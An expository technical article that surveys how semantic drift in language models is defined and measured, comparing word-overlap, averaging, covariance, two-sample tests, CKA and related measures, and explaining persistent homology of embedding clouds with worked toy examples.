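# Detecting Semantic Drift in Language Models from the Topology of Their Embeddings

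## What semantic drift means and how text becomes points in space

Semantic drift is a change in meaning between two times, two texts, two models or two stages of processing inside one model. Linguists have long studied such changes in the history of words, and researchers now study them in language models, which generate text by predicting one small piece at a time. A word may keep its spelling while its meaning changes, and a model may keep giving the same answers while the numbers it computes to produce them change. Some researchers use such numbers to represent texts as points in a space, then describe the arrangement of the points with topology, the branch of mathematics concerned with properties such as how many separate pieces a shape has and whether it encloses a hole. Whether this reveals anything that simpler statistics miss depends a good deal on the kind of drift and on where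 in the model one looks.

### From tokens to a cloud of points

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one such as "salamander" may take several. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with one dimension for each number. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer passes the embeddings of a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's numbers using the tokens around it or, in most models that generate text, only those before it. A token's numbers at a given layer are its hidden state. The word "sick" enters the first layer with the same embedding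 whether it means "ill" or "very cool", but its later hidden states can differ because the neighbouring words differ.

At the top of the stack the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token that might come next. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, write this step as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

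where x is the text so far, f(x) is the final hidden state, and g(y) is a second vector, the unembedding, that belongs to the candidate token y. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The result is a raw score, or logit. The exponentials and the sum over all candidates y′ (about 50,000 of them in the older model GPT-2) turn the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest.

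Positions in such a space carry information about meaning because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, an assumption known as the distributional hypothesis. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

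As a toy example, suppose an embedding model has only two dimensions and puts "I saw the doctor" at (3, 4), "I took a trip to the hospital" at (4, 3) and "That salamander is sick!" at (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so the similarity of the two medical sentences is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and that of the doctor and salamander sentences is (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0. These three points form a very small point cloud. With a thousand more sentences, the cloud might have dense clumps with gaps between them, and perhaps a ring around an empty middle. Persistent homology records such clusters and holes at every distance scale.

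Researchers choose what each point represents. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, ran 750 prompts through a model and kept the hidden state of each prompt's final token at five layers, so each layer gave a cloud of 750 points, one per prompt. Other researchers average over all the tokens in a text to get one point per text. Those who study word history often use one point for each occurrence of a single word. The same topological feature can therefore mean quite different things, since a cluster might be a group of prompts in one study and a group of uses of one word in another.

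### What changes, and compared with what

In historical linguistics, semantic drift is a change in the meaning of a word. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) gives several English examples: *queen* narrowed from "wife" or "woman" to a sovereign or a king's wife, *nice* moved from "foolish" to "pleasant", *board* passed from a table to the people around it and then to a governing body, and *grasp* acquired the sense "understand". Researchers infer such changes by comparing a word's contexts in texts from two periods, taking a difference in contexts as evidence of a difference in sense.

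Older methods gave each word a single vector per period, but contextual models produce one for each occurrence, so measuring change now means comparing two sets of embeddings. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, compare a word's earlier occurrences with its later ones. They also warn that when researchers ran change detectors over full vocabularies, many of the highest-scoring words reflected a change of topic or domain rather than of sense. Human judgement is only a rough standard for checking these detectors. In the most influential shared test, agreement between annotators was about 0.52 for English and 0.60 for German, and Phan-Tat and colleagues argue that the official labels missed a shift in the German noun *Seminar* from a university department to a course.

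The same idea extends from single words to a whole vocabulary. *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field* (Wittek, Darányi and colleagues, 2015) treats drift as the displacement of terms in a vector space from one period to the next. The researchers followed the terms in 12.8 million Amazon book reviews and checked whether terms that lay close together were also related in WordNet, a lexical database. The agreement fell over time, but the decline was not statistically significant.

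Another comparison is between the texts people send to a model and a reference, usually the model's training data. The concern is that the model will perform worse as incoming texts move away from those data. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) divides this movement into three parts. Vocabulary drift is a difference in how often content words occur, regardless of their meaning. "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" differ greatly in vocabulary but describe much the same scene. Structural drift is a difference in grammatical pattern. "Yesterday, I was surprised by a dog" and "Usually, she is recognized by the audience" have almost no words in common but nearly the same pattern. Semantic drift is a difference in meaning, which can be small even when words and grammar differ, as with "I saw the doctor" and "I took a trip to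 the hospital." Meaning can also differ when the wording is identical, as when "That salamander is sick!" is used by different people or at different times.

Across their tasks, Chang and colleagues found correlations of 0.10 to 0.50 between their measures of the three parts, so the division is less clean in data than in theory. They also warn that embeddings reflect a sentence's vocabulary and grammar as well as its meaning, which is why their measure of semantic drift compares embeddings of the same word in the two datasets instead of embeddings of whole texts. The warning applies to every method that starts from embeddings, including topological ones, because a change in the writers' style can move the cloud.

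Input drift seems to affect model performance. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested question answering on passages that had diverged in meaning from earlier versions. Accuracy tended to fall as similarity fell, with a mean correlation of 0.68 across tasks and models. The correlation varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.29 if that is what the reported ± denotes. Human readers showed no consistent decline on the same questions, so the later passages were probably no harder to answer from.

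Semantic drift is different from concept drift, an older term in machine learning. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey, defines concept drift without reference to meaning, as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels. Its example is facial recognition during the pandemic, when faces began to appear in masks.

For semantic drift, the same survey uses a definition that applies to generated text. Researchers had used the term in various ways, so Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) proposed a unifying definition in *Know When To Stop*, in which "generated text diverges from the subject matter designated by the prompt" and becomes less relevant, coherent or truthful. To measure drift, they asked models for short biographies, had a second model check each fact, and looked for the point that best separates correct facts before it from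 incorrect facts after it. In 37% of the biographies written by Meta's LLaMa2-70B, this point fell within the first tenth of the facts.

The 2024 definition also covers factual errors that we wouldn't ordinarily call changes of meaning. One of the biographies stays on its subject, the actor Matthew Perry, but towards the end it attributes to him a university and a fraternity that were not his. The embedding of that false sentence might well lie close to the embedding of the true one, so a method that uses only the positions of sentences could miss the error. A detector that works well on text that strays from its topic may therefore not work well on false text.

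In the remaining sense, the model itself changes. Malhotra and colleagues hold the prompts fixed and compare a model's hidden states across successive checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. One can also compare the hidden states of the same tokens across the layers of a fixed model. That comparison needs more caution because each layer is meant to transform its input, so some movement is just normal computation.

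Words can also shift their meaning in a model's own writing. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer and leaves the written reasoning before it unconstrained. One small model trained this way on school mathematics problems confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. They prove that this kind of training permits unlimited drift from human language, while training a model to imitate given texts caps the drift. In their experiments, reward training produced more drift than imitation on tasks that the starting model could not already do.

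They add a thought experiment relevant to hidden drift, in which a model writes reasoning just like that of people who fail at a task, but follows it with correct answers. Although the sentences are the same, they must have come to mean something different to the model.

### Four levels at which drift can show

Drift may appear at one level of a model's operation but not at another. The sampled text is the string of tokens the model produced on one occasion. The next-token probabilities give the probability of every candidate token at each step, and the model draws the text from them. Behaviour on a task is a score over many outputs, such as the share of questions answered correctly or of harmful requests refused. The hidden states are numbers the model computes internally and uses to calculate the next-token probabilities.

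The sampled text is the easiest of these to inspect, but it is a poor guide to meaning. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how far repeated outputs differ by counting the words they share. It acknowledged that these counts flag harmless paraphrases as drift, and that outputs may differ in meaning even when their wording does not.

A model's text can move in embedding space while its behaviour on the task stays the same. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), models wrote code and explained it while the experimenters altered the prompt in steps, first masking the function's name and then replacing words with jargon. Masking the name alone raised the median cosine distance between the new explanation and the original from 0 to about 0.24. Yet over half of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more came with code that kept the original algorithm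 and still passed the original tests.

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models on conversations selected for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. In the three that had not already been trained to follow instructions, the hidden states reorganised while the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 2 to 3% throughout, which they treat as noise. Next-token probabilities also changed between successive checkpoints, so the outputs did not conceal the drift. The refusal rate is a coarse score, and these models hardly refused anything to begin with.

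A claim that drift was "invisible in the tokens" can therefore mean at least three things. It may mean that one output happened to match. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 before training and 0.55 after it, and "no" is the only other answer. A program that always picks the most likely token prints "yes" both times, and even two random draws, one from before training and one from after, agree 52% of the time. Anyone who drew a few hundred samples from each version or read the probabilities could see the change.

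It may also mean that a behavioural score, such as the refusal rate, did not change. The score is based on many outputs, so chance agreement is less of a concern, but it measures only what it was designed to count. Gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others, and a model can change its tone, its reasons or its second choices without affecting the score.

The remaining claim is that every output probability stayed the same for every input. This is much stronger, and it limits the drift possible inside the model. If two models of the form given above agree in all their probabilities, and their vectors spread over every dimension of the space, then their final hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear map. This means that rotating, stretching or shearing the whole space at once can turn one set of hidden states into the other.

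Such a map can still change distances a lot. In the toy example, we can divide the second coordinate of every sentence by ten, which moves the doctor to (3, 0.4) and the salamander to (4, −0.3), and multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding by ten. Each product f(x)·g(y) stays the same, so no probability changes, but the cosine similarity of the two sentences rises from 0 to about 0.98. A measure that relies on distances or angles would report a large drift between two models with identical outputs, even though it is hard to see in what sense any meaning has changed.

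Models rarely agree exactly, and near agreement guarantees much less. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, even when no linear map relates the models' final hidden states. They construct such a pair by shuffling the unembeddings among the tokens, arranging the second model's hidden states so that each still favours the same top token, and then lengthening all the unembeddings. Both models then give nearly all the probability to that top token, so their disagreement about the unlikely tokens adds very little to the KL divergence.

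The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that closeness of the logits does guarantee similar hidden states. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if no token's probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the bound on the squared distance carries a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million and the guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice. The paper also reports an experiment in which an image model trained to copy another's predictions by minimising KL divergence lost much of the linear structure that had encoded recognisable attributes in the original.

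All of this concerns the last layer, but many topological studies look at earlier ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the analysis to earlier layers, provided there are limits on how much the rest of the network stretches or compresses small differences, which is difficult to test. Experimenters also can't check that two models agree on every possible input, so they compare probabilities on a fixed set of prompts, and models that agree on those may differ on others. A shift in the hidden states might then be the first sign of a difference that those prompts didn't reveal, or it might be a harmless change of coordinates like the shrunken axis above, and we can't tell which from the hidden states alone.

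## Standard measures of drift and what each can miss

Every measure of drift fails to detect some changes. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, with half the points at −1 and half at +1, and an update moves them to −2 and +2 respectively. The average stays at 0, but the variance, the mean squared distance from the average, rises from 1 to 4. Some common measures miss this change completely, and others are designed to ignore it.

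### Word overlap, averages and covariances

The cheapest measure uses no embeddings. Jaccard similarity takes the sets A and B of distinct words in two texts and divides the number of words they share by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

"I saw the doctor" and "I took a trip to the hospital" share two of their nine distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity J is 0.22 although the meanings are close. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have J = 1 because they use the same words, although they describe different events.

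Even an unchanged model's answers to the same prompt overlap imperfectly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* repeated the same prompts 20 to 30 times on two models and compared the answers. At temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from token choice, the mean similarity was 0.89 for GPT-4o mini and 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, it fell to 0.52 and 0.47. At that setting, a similarity of 0.5 between answers from before and after an update would therefore not be evidence of drift. The paper calls word overlap a conservative lower bound on drift, which seems inconsistent with its own warning about harmless paraphrases.

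Embeddings reduce the problem of paraphrase, and the simplest way to use them is to compare averages. If μ_X is the average of the n old embeddings and μ_Y that of the new ones, the cosine distance between them is

d = 1 − (μ_X · μ_Y) / (‖μ_X‖ ‖μ_Y‖),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In the one-dimensional example both averages are 0, and the cosine of a zero vector is undefined. If we give every point a second coordinate of 5, the average is (0, 5) before and after the update, and d is exactly 0. Movements in opposite directions cancel in the average, so a stream of customer questions could split into two new topics on either side of the old one without moving it. Cosine distance also ignores any movement of the average straight towards or away from the origin.

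The covariance matrix records spread. It is

Σ_X = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ_X)(xᵢ − μ_X)ᵀ,

with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and, elsewhere, a number for each pair of coordinates that shows how far they rise and fall together. A simple measure of drift is ‖Σ_X − Σ_Y‖_F, where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example this is |1 − 4| = 3, so the covariance detects what the average missed.

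Two different clouds can still have the same average and covariance. If an eighth of the points are at −2, three quarters at 0 and an eighth at +2, the average is 0 and the variance is 1, just as for the original points at −1 and +1, but there are three groups instead of two. In more dimensions, clouds with the same average and covariance can also differ in their holes. Covariance is also hard to estimate in high dimensions, because the number of entries grows with the square of the dimension. Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a few hundred prompts.

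### Tests that respond to any difference

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that two sets of points come from the same distribution, and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. Some of these tests will detect any difference at all, given enough data. One approach pools the two samples and looks at which points lie next to which. In a preprint, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, treat one sample as a reference, such as trusted texts, and the other as a query that may have drifted. They find the k nearest neighbours of each reference point in the pooled sample and count how many are reference points too:

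T = Σᵢ Σᵣ 1[the r-th nearest neighbour of xᵢ is a reference point],

where i runs over the n₁ reference points, r runs from 1 to k, and 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If both samples come from the same distribution, the expected count is k·n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the size of the pooled sample. With 250 points in each sample and k = 1, that is 124.75. In the one-dimensional example, if we scatter the points very slightly so that no two coincide, every old point's nearest neighbour is another old point and T is 250.

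Zakharov and colleagues prove that, as the samples grow, T/(nk) approaches

∫ τ²f(x)² / (τf(x) + (1 − τ)g(x)) dx,

where f and g are the densities of the reference and query distributions and τ is the reference sample's share of the points. This integral takes its smallest value, τ², only when f and g are the same distribution.

Their experiments with artificial data used 250 points per sample in 2 to 2,500 dimensions. When only the average moved, MMD and Hotelling's T² test, which compares averages, had the highest detection rates. When only the spread changed, ASK-NN had the highest detection rate and MMD came close. An older symmetric test by Norbert Henze, which also counts the query points whose nearest neighbour is a query point, lost almost all its power in that case.

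Simple geometry probably explains the failure. Suppose the data have d dimensions, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in the reference sample and σ in the query sample. The typical squared distance is then 2d between two reference points, (1 + σ²)d between a reference point and a query point, and 2σ²d between two query points. When σ exceeds 1, the nearest neighbour of almost every point, from either sample, is therefore a reference point. ASK-NN gives a count near 250, twice what chance predicts. Henze's count, which includes each point whose nearest neighbour is from its own sample, includes all 250 reference points and almost none of the 250 query points. The total is near 250 out of 500, almost exactly the chance value.

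The same calculation suggests a weakness in ASK-NN. If the query cloud shrinks, the nearest neighbours are mostly query points and the count falls towards 0, but the test reports a difference only when the count is high. The experiments varied σ from 1 to 10, so they did not include a shrinking cloud. The test would still work with enough data, because the proof covers every kind of difference, but in high dimensions it may need more data than anyone has. Anyone who suspects that a model's outputs are becoming more alike could swap the two samples or also count unusually low values as evidence.

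On real text the differences between the tests were smaller. Zakharov and colleagues used the hidden states of a prompt's tokens as the reference and those of the model's answer as the query. They used T to score hallucination, meaning an answer that the supplied text doesn't support. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a sound one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Across three datasets and two models, the AUC was 0.54 to 0.78 for ASK-NN and 0.53 to 0.73 for MMD. Henze's test was within 0.03 of ASK-NN in every case, so the problem with changes of spread had little visible effect on these results.

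In another experiment, which compared abstracts written by humans and by GPT-4, ASK-NN's theoretical formula gave false alarms at the wrong rate. The researchers corrected this by mixing the two samples, shuffling the labels many times, and checking how often a shuffled count was as extreme as the real one.

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, compares all pairs of points instead of only neighbours. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

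k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they separate. Here σ is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the similarity falls. With x and x′ from one distribution and y and y′ from the other,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average over pairs. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 among the old points, 0.500 among the new ones and 0.309 between old and new, so MMD² is about 0.45.

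The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that the population MMD, the value computed from the full distributions rather than from samples, is zero only if the two distributions are equal. So when an MMD test on independent samples fails to detect a real difference, either the sample was too small or the bandwidth was unsuitable. With σ = 100, MMD² in the example drops to about 0.00000007, which is still above zero but roughly thirty times smaller than the chance fluctuations in samples of 250 points each.

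This limits what topology can add. Persistent homology uses the distances within a cloud, and independent samples from equal distributions have the same statistical behaviour, including in their clusters and holes. So a topological method can't detect a difference between two distributions when their population MMD is zero. It might still need fewer points, avoid the choice of a bandwidth, ignore changes that don't matter, or describe the change more usefully. These would be worthwhile advantages, but an experiment in which topology beats only the distance between averages doesn't establish any of them.

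### Comparing two versions of a model

MMD uses distances between points in one model's cloud and points in the other's, which mean little if the two models use different coordinates. It also does not account for which point belongs to which text. If an update made the doctor sentence and the salamander sentence swap places, the cloud would be unchanged and MMD would be zero. Researchers can avoid both problems by running the same inputs through both models and comparing the results input by input.

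The best-known measure of this kind is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X and Y hold the hidden states of the same n inputs in two models, with one row per input, after we subtract the average from each column. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

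The numerator equals the sum of (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ) over all pairs of inputs i and j. CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, and the models need not have the same number of dimensions. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change if we rotate, shift, or uniformly enlarge one of the clouds. In the one-dimensional example, X = (−1, 1) and Y = (−2, 2), so CKA is 4²/(2 × 8) = 1 and does not detect the drift.

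Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances over invariance to every invertible linear map, which would include unequal stretching. They proved that a measure with the broader invariance can't distinguish representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, where earlier measures failed.

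But CKA can fall even when a model's outputs haven't changed. Dividing the second coordinate of the three toy sentences by ten lowers CKA to 0.67, although the unembeddings can offset this exactly. Mild stretching changes CKA only slightly. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making models forget data, proves that the change in CKA is of the same order as the stretch. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating some features can push CKA all the way towards 0, even though the representations are still linearly equivalent. A derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. CKA depends on the sizes of distances too, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that stretching all distances while keeping their order can change it without altering the overlap of nearest neighbours.

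CKA can also be too high. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the standard version approaches 1 even for unrelated data as the number of features grows relative to the number of samples. For two tables of independent random numbers with n rows and p columns, the value is about p/(n + p), or 0.85 with 750 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. Real hidden states usually vary mostly in a few directions, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still hide drift. The paper recommends a debiased version that removes the effect. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that variants of CKA can give different values on the same data, so a score means little unless researchers specify the variant.

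CKA discards scale, but a change of scale can matter to a language model, because multiplying the final hidden state by two doubles every logit and makes the probabilities more extreme. In a preprint, Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, compare a base model with variants of it and keep scale as a separate quantity. The variants come from quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, or from LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. Let Z_T and Z_P hold the final hidden states of the base and the variant for the same n tokens, and let ρ_T and ρ_P be their root-mean-square lengths. When both models use the same coordinates, the mean squared distance between matching rows splits exactly:

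(1/n)‖Z_T − Z_P‖²_F = (ρ_T − ρ_P)² + 2ρ_Tρ_P(1 − Ω).

Here Ω is the sum of the dot products of matching rows, divided by ‖Z_T‖_F ‖Z_P‖_F. It equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. In the one-dimensional example, the lengths are 1 and 2 and Ω is 1, so the scale term accounts for the whole squared distance of 1 and the shape term is zero.

Another term measures the difference between the models' output heads, the matrices of unembeddings that turn hidden states into logits. Lin and Sun combine the three terms into an upper limit on the difference between the models' cross-entropy losses, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to the correct next token. The hidden-state part of this limit is the root-mean-square distance between matching rows, multiplied by the largest distance between any two unembeddings in the base model.

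The split does help to locate damage. When Lin and Sun reduced Llama 3.1 8B to about two bits per weight, the scale term was about 24 and the shape term about 9,000 on a set of exam questions. In a six-bit version of Qwen3 8B, the hidden states hardly moved, and the quantized output head accounted for three quarters of the limit. Fine-tuning Llama on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, made its hidden states longer on all five benchmarks, while fine-tuning on a test of social bias made them shorter on two. CKA would not show such differences in length.

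The limit is very loose. It was 268 for the two-bit Llama, whose loss changed by 0.37. Lin and Sun therefore use it only to rank variants. For quantized models, its mean rank correlation with the change in loss was 0.875, compared with 0.899 for CKA, and they found no significant difference between the measures after correcting for multiple comparisons. When they cut the sample from 512 to 8 sequences per benchmark, their preferred version still ranked the variants well (0.93), as did CKA (0.90). The change in loss measured on the same eight sequences did worse (0.80), so geometry may be more useful than the loss when data are scarce.

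PRISM does not use "shape" in its topological sense. If we rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees in the same plane, Ω would fall to 0 although no distance within the cloud had changed. Lin and Sun also define a version that avoids this problem by finding the best rotation before comparing the points. Neither version can distinguish a cloud that has split in two from one whose points have scattered if Ω is the same for both. PRISM also uses only the final hidden states, so it does not measure drift in earlier layers.

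MENTIS covers the earlier layers, and it measures the direction in which the model can be pushed towards an answer. Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, a preprint, compare models trained to follow instructions with versions that have had further training on preferences between answers. For a prompt x and a target token y, they apply the unembeddings to the hidden state h at a given layer, as though the model ended there, and compute

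v = ∇ₕ log p(y | x),

the direction in which a small change to h would raise the probability of y fastest. The angle between the v of one model and that of the other shows how far training has turned this direction. They also add up the angles between the directions at successive layers of one model and call the total torsion.

Under the standard formula for next-token probabilities, the gradient is v = g(y) − Σ p(y′ | x) g(y′), where g(y) is the unembedding of y and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. If two versions of a model share their unembeddings, v can differ only where the probabilities differ. At the last layer, these are the model's output probabilities, so any change in v also appears in them. At earlier layers, v can reveal changes that the output probabilities don't show, but it still misses any movement that leaves the layer's own predictions unchanged.

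For most of their results, Saha and colleagues use a matrix version of torsion. They multiply the centred hidden states of one layer by those of the next to get a matrix M, and take the Frobenius norm of (M − Mᵀ)/2. If a layer only stretched every token's hidden state by the same factor, M would be symmetric and the norm would be zero, so this version isolates rotation. Because they first reduce the hidden states to 64 dimensions, it misses any rotation outside those dimensions.

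The evidence for MENTIS is rather weak. In four pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, torsion started at about 0.97 to 0.99 and changed by 0.002 to 0.008, less than 1%. It varied more between concepts than CKA did, but noise can also cause such variation. The reported AUC of 0.89 is for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, so it does not show how well MENTIS detects drift. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the layer of greatest change was 20 on average with a standard deviation of 13, so it hardly shows where in that model the change occurred.

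The appendix also gives the same download name for both models in the Mistral pair, and likewise for the Llama pair. Two copies of one model should show no change. When the researchers compared a model with itself, they measured shifts below 0.0001, yet they report shifts of 0.0016 to 0.0078 for these pairs. The names may be misprints, but until someone confirms this, the results for OLMo and Tülu are safer to rely on.

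Pandey (2025), in *Zero-Direction Probing*, takes the opposite approach from measures that follow the main directions of variation. The idea is to find directions that the base model never uses and check whether the updated model uses them. If H holds the base model's hidden states at some layer and the columns of V₀ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions in which every row of H is zero, then HV₀ = 0. For the updated model's hidden states Ĥ, the leakage is

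SNL = ‖ĤV₀‖²_F / ‖Ĥ‖²_F,

the share of the squared length that lies in the formerly unused directions. Put the three toy sentences in three dimensions, at (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (4, −3, 0). If an update moves the doctor sentence to (3, 4, 1), the leakage is 1/76. But if an update moved all three sentences to the single point (4, 3, 0), erasing every difference between them, the leakage would be zero. By design the method ignores anything that happens within the directions already in use.

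The paper is purely theoretical, and part of the theory is wrong. Pandey claims that any leakage makes the smallest eigenvalue of ΔHᵀΔH positive, where ΔH is the change in the hidden states. The change would then have to extend in every direction. But when only the doctor sentence moves, ΔH has a single nonzero entry and the smallest eigenvalue is 0. The paper's inequality supports the claim only for the largest eigenvalue.

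The method might also be hard to use in practice. With 750 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,346 directions are unused because there are too few prompts to fill the space. Hidden states from new prompts would extend into those directions even if the model hadn't changed, so the comparison needs the same prompts throughout. The proposed alarm threshold assumes that the updated hidden states are pure random noise, which puts it at about 0.82 here. An update could therefore move four fifths of the hidden states' squared length into the unused directions without triggering the alarm.

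## How persistent homology measures the shape of a cloud of embeddings

Two clouds can have the same average and covariance even if only one has a hole in the middle. Cloud A has four points, at the corners of a square (±0.5, ±0.5). Cloud B has a point at the centre and four corners slightly further out, at (±0.559, ±0.559). Both clouds have an average of (0, 0), a variance of 0.25 in each coordinate, and no correlation between the coordinates. Persistent homology can distinguish them because it detects the hole in cloud A.

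### From points to a barcode

The calculation uses only the distance between each pair of points. In A, neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners are √2 (about 1.414) apart. In B, neighbouring corners are 1.118 apart, opposite corners are 1.581 apart, and the centre is 0.791 from every corner.

We then choose a scale r and join every two points whose distance is at most r. Wherever three points are all joined to one another, we fill in the triangle between them. Wherever four are, we fill in the solid tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale r. As r grows from zero, edges and triangles appear but never disappear, so each complex contains all the earlier ones.

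In A, nothing changes until r = 1, when all four sides appear. They join the four separate points into one group, so three groups end. They also form a loop around a hole, because no triangle is filled without the diagonals. At r = 1.414 the diagonals appear, the triangles fill, and the hole closes. The barcode therefore has three H0 bars from 0 to 1, one H0 bar that never ends because one group always remains, and one H1 bar from 1 to 1.414.

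In B, the centre joins all four corners at r = 0.791, which gives four H0 bars from 0 to 0.791. These edges form a cross, which has no loop. At r = 1.118 the sides of the square appear, but each side completes a triangle with the centre, and that triangle fills at once. The diagonals, which appear at r = 1.581, add no hole either, so B has no H1 bar of positive length.

The scale at which a feature appears is its birth, and the scale at which it disappears is its death. A persistence diagram plots each bar as a point with its birth on one axis and its death on the other. The points for long bars lie far from the diagonal, where birth equals death.

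For larger clouds a program finds the holes with linear algebra. Otter, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, describe the usual version, which represents any set of edges as a list of zeros and ones and adds such lists with the rule 1 + 1 = 0, so that anything counted twice cancels. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is its three sides. If d₁ takes edges to their endpoints and d₂ takes triangles to their sides, the number of holes at a given scale is

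β₁ = dim ker d₁ − rank d₂.

The first term counts the independent closed loops, which are sets of edges whose endpoints all cancel. The second counts the independent loops that triangles fill. At r = 1, A has four edges, and three would be enough to connect the points, so there is 4 − 3 = 1 independent loop. There are no triangles to fill it, so β₁ = 1. At r = 1.414, there are six edges and 6 − 3 = 3 independent loops. There are also four triangles, but the boundary of the fourth is the sum of the other three boundaries, so together they fill three independent loops and β₁ = 3 − 3 = 0.

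We can't tell from these counts alone whether a hole at one scale is the same hole at the next. But each complex contains the earlier ones, so a loop found at one scale is still there at every larger scale, and the program can check whether triangles have since filled it. Otter and colleagues cite a theorem that this tracking always produces one well-defined set of bars.

### Which choices affect the bars

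Birth and death values depend on the convention for joining points. *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) joins two points when their distance is at most 2ε instead of ε, which halves every birth and death. The loop in A would then last from 0.5 to 0.707. Otter and colleagues use one convention in their introduction and the other in their formal definition, so comparing bars across studies requires checking which one each study uses.

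The 2ε version comes from placing a ball of radius ε around each point, so that two balls touch when their centres are 2ε apart. The related Čech complex fills a triangle only when all three balls share a point. If three points are at distance 1 from one another, their balls touch in pairs at radius 0.5 but leave a gap in the middle until the radius reaches 0.577. The Čech complex has a hole until the gap closes, whereas the Vietoris–Rips complex fills the triangle as soon as its sides appear.

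The two constructions never disagree by much. Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, give the relation

Rips(r) ⊆ Čech(r) ⊆ Rips(2r),

where r is the largest allowed distance for Rips and the radius of the balls for Čech. The Čech complex has the better theory, since for points in ordinary space it has exactly the same holes as the union of the balls. Vietoris–Rips is more practical because it needs only a table of distances. Malhotra and colleagues use it for their study of fine-tuning, and so do Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, a study of manipulated inputs that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

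The choice of distance matters more. Chazal and Michel warn that it may be critical to the method's results. With cosine distance, for example, the corners of A and those of B would give the same barcode, and B's centre would have no defined distance to any other point.

Even with straight-line distance, the harmless change of coordinates described earlier can change the bars. If we divide the second coordinate of every point in A by ten, the corners move to (±0.5, ±0.05), and the loop lasts only from 1 to 1.005. Fay and colleagues describe persistent homology as coordinate-free. This is true of rotations, reflections and shifts, which preserve all distances, but not of unequal stretching.

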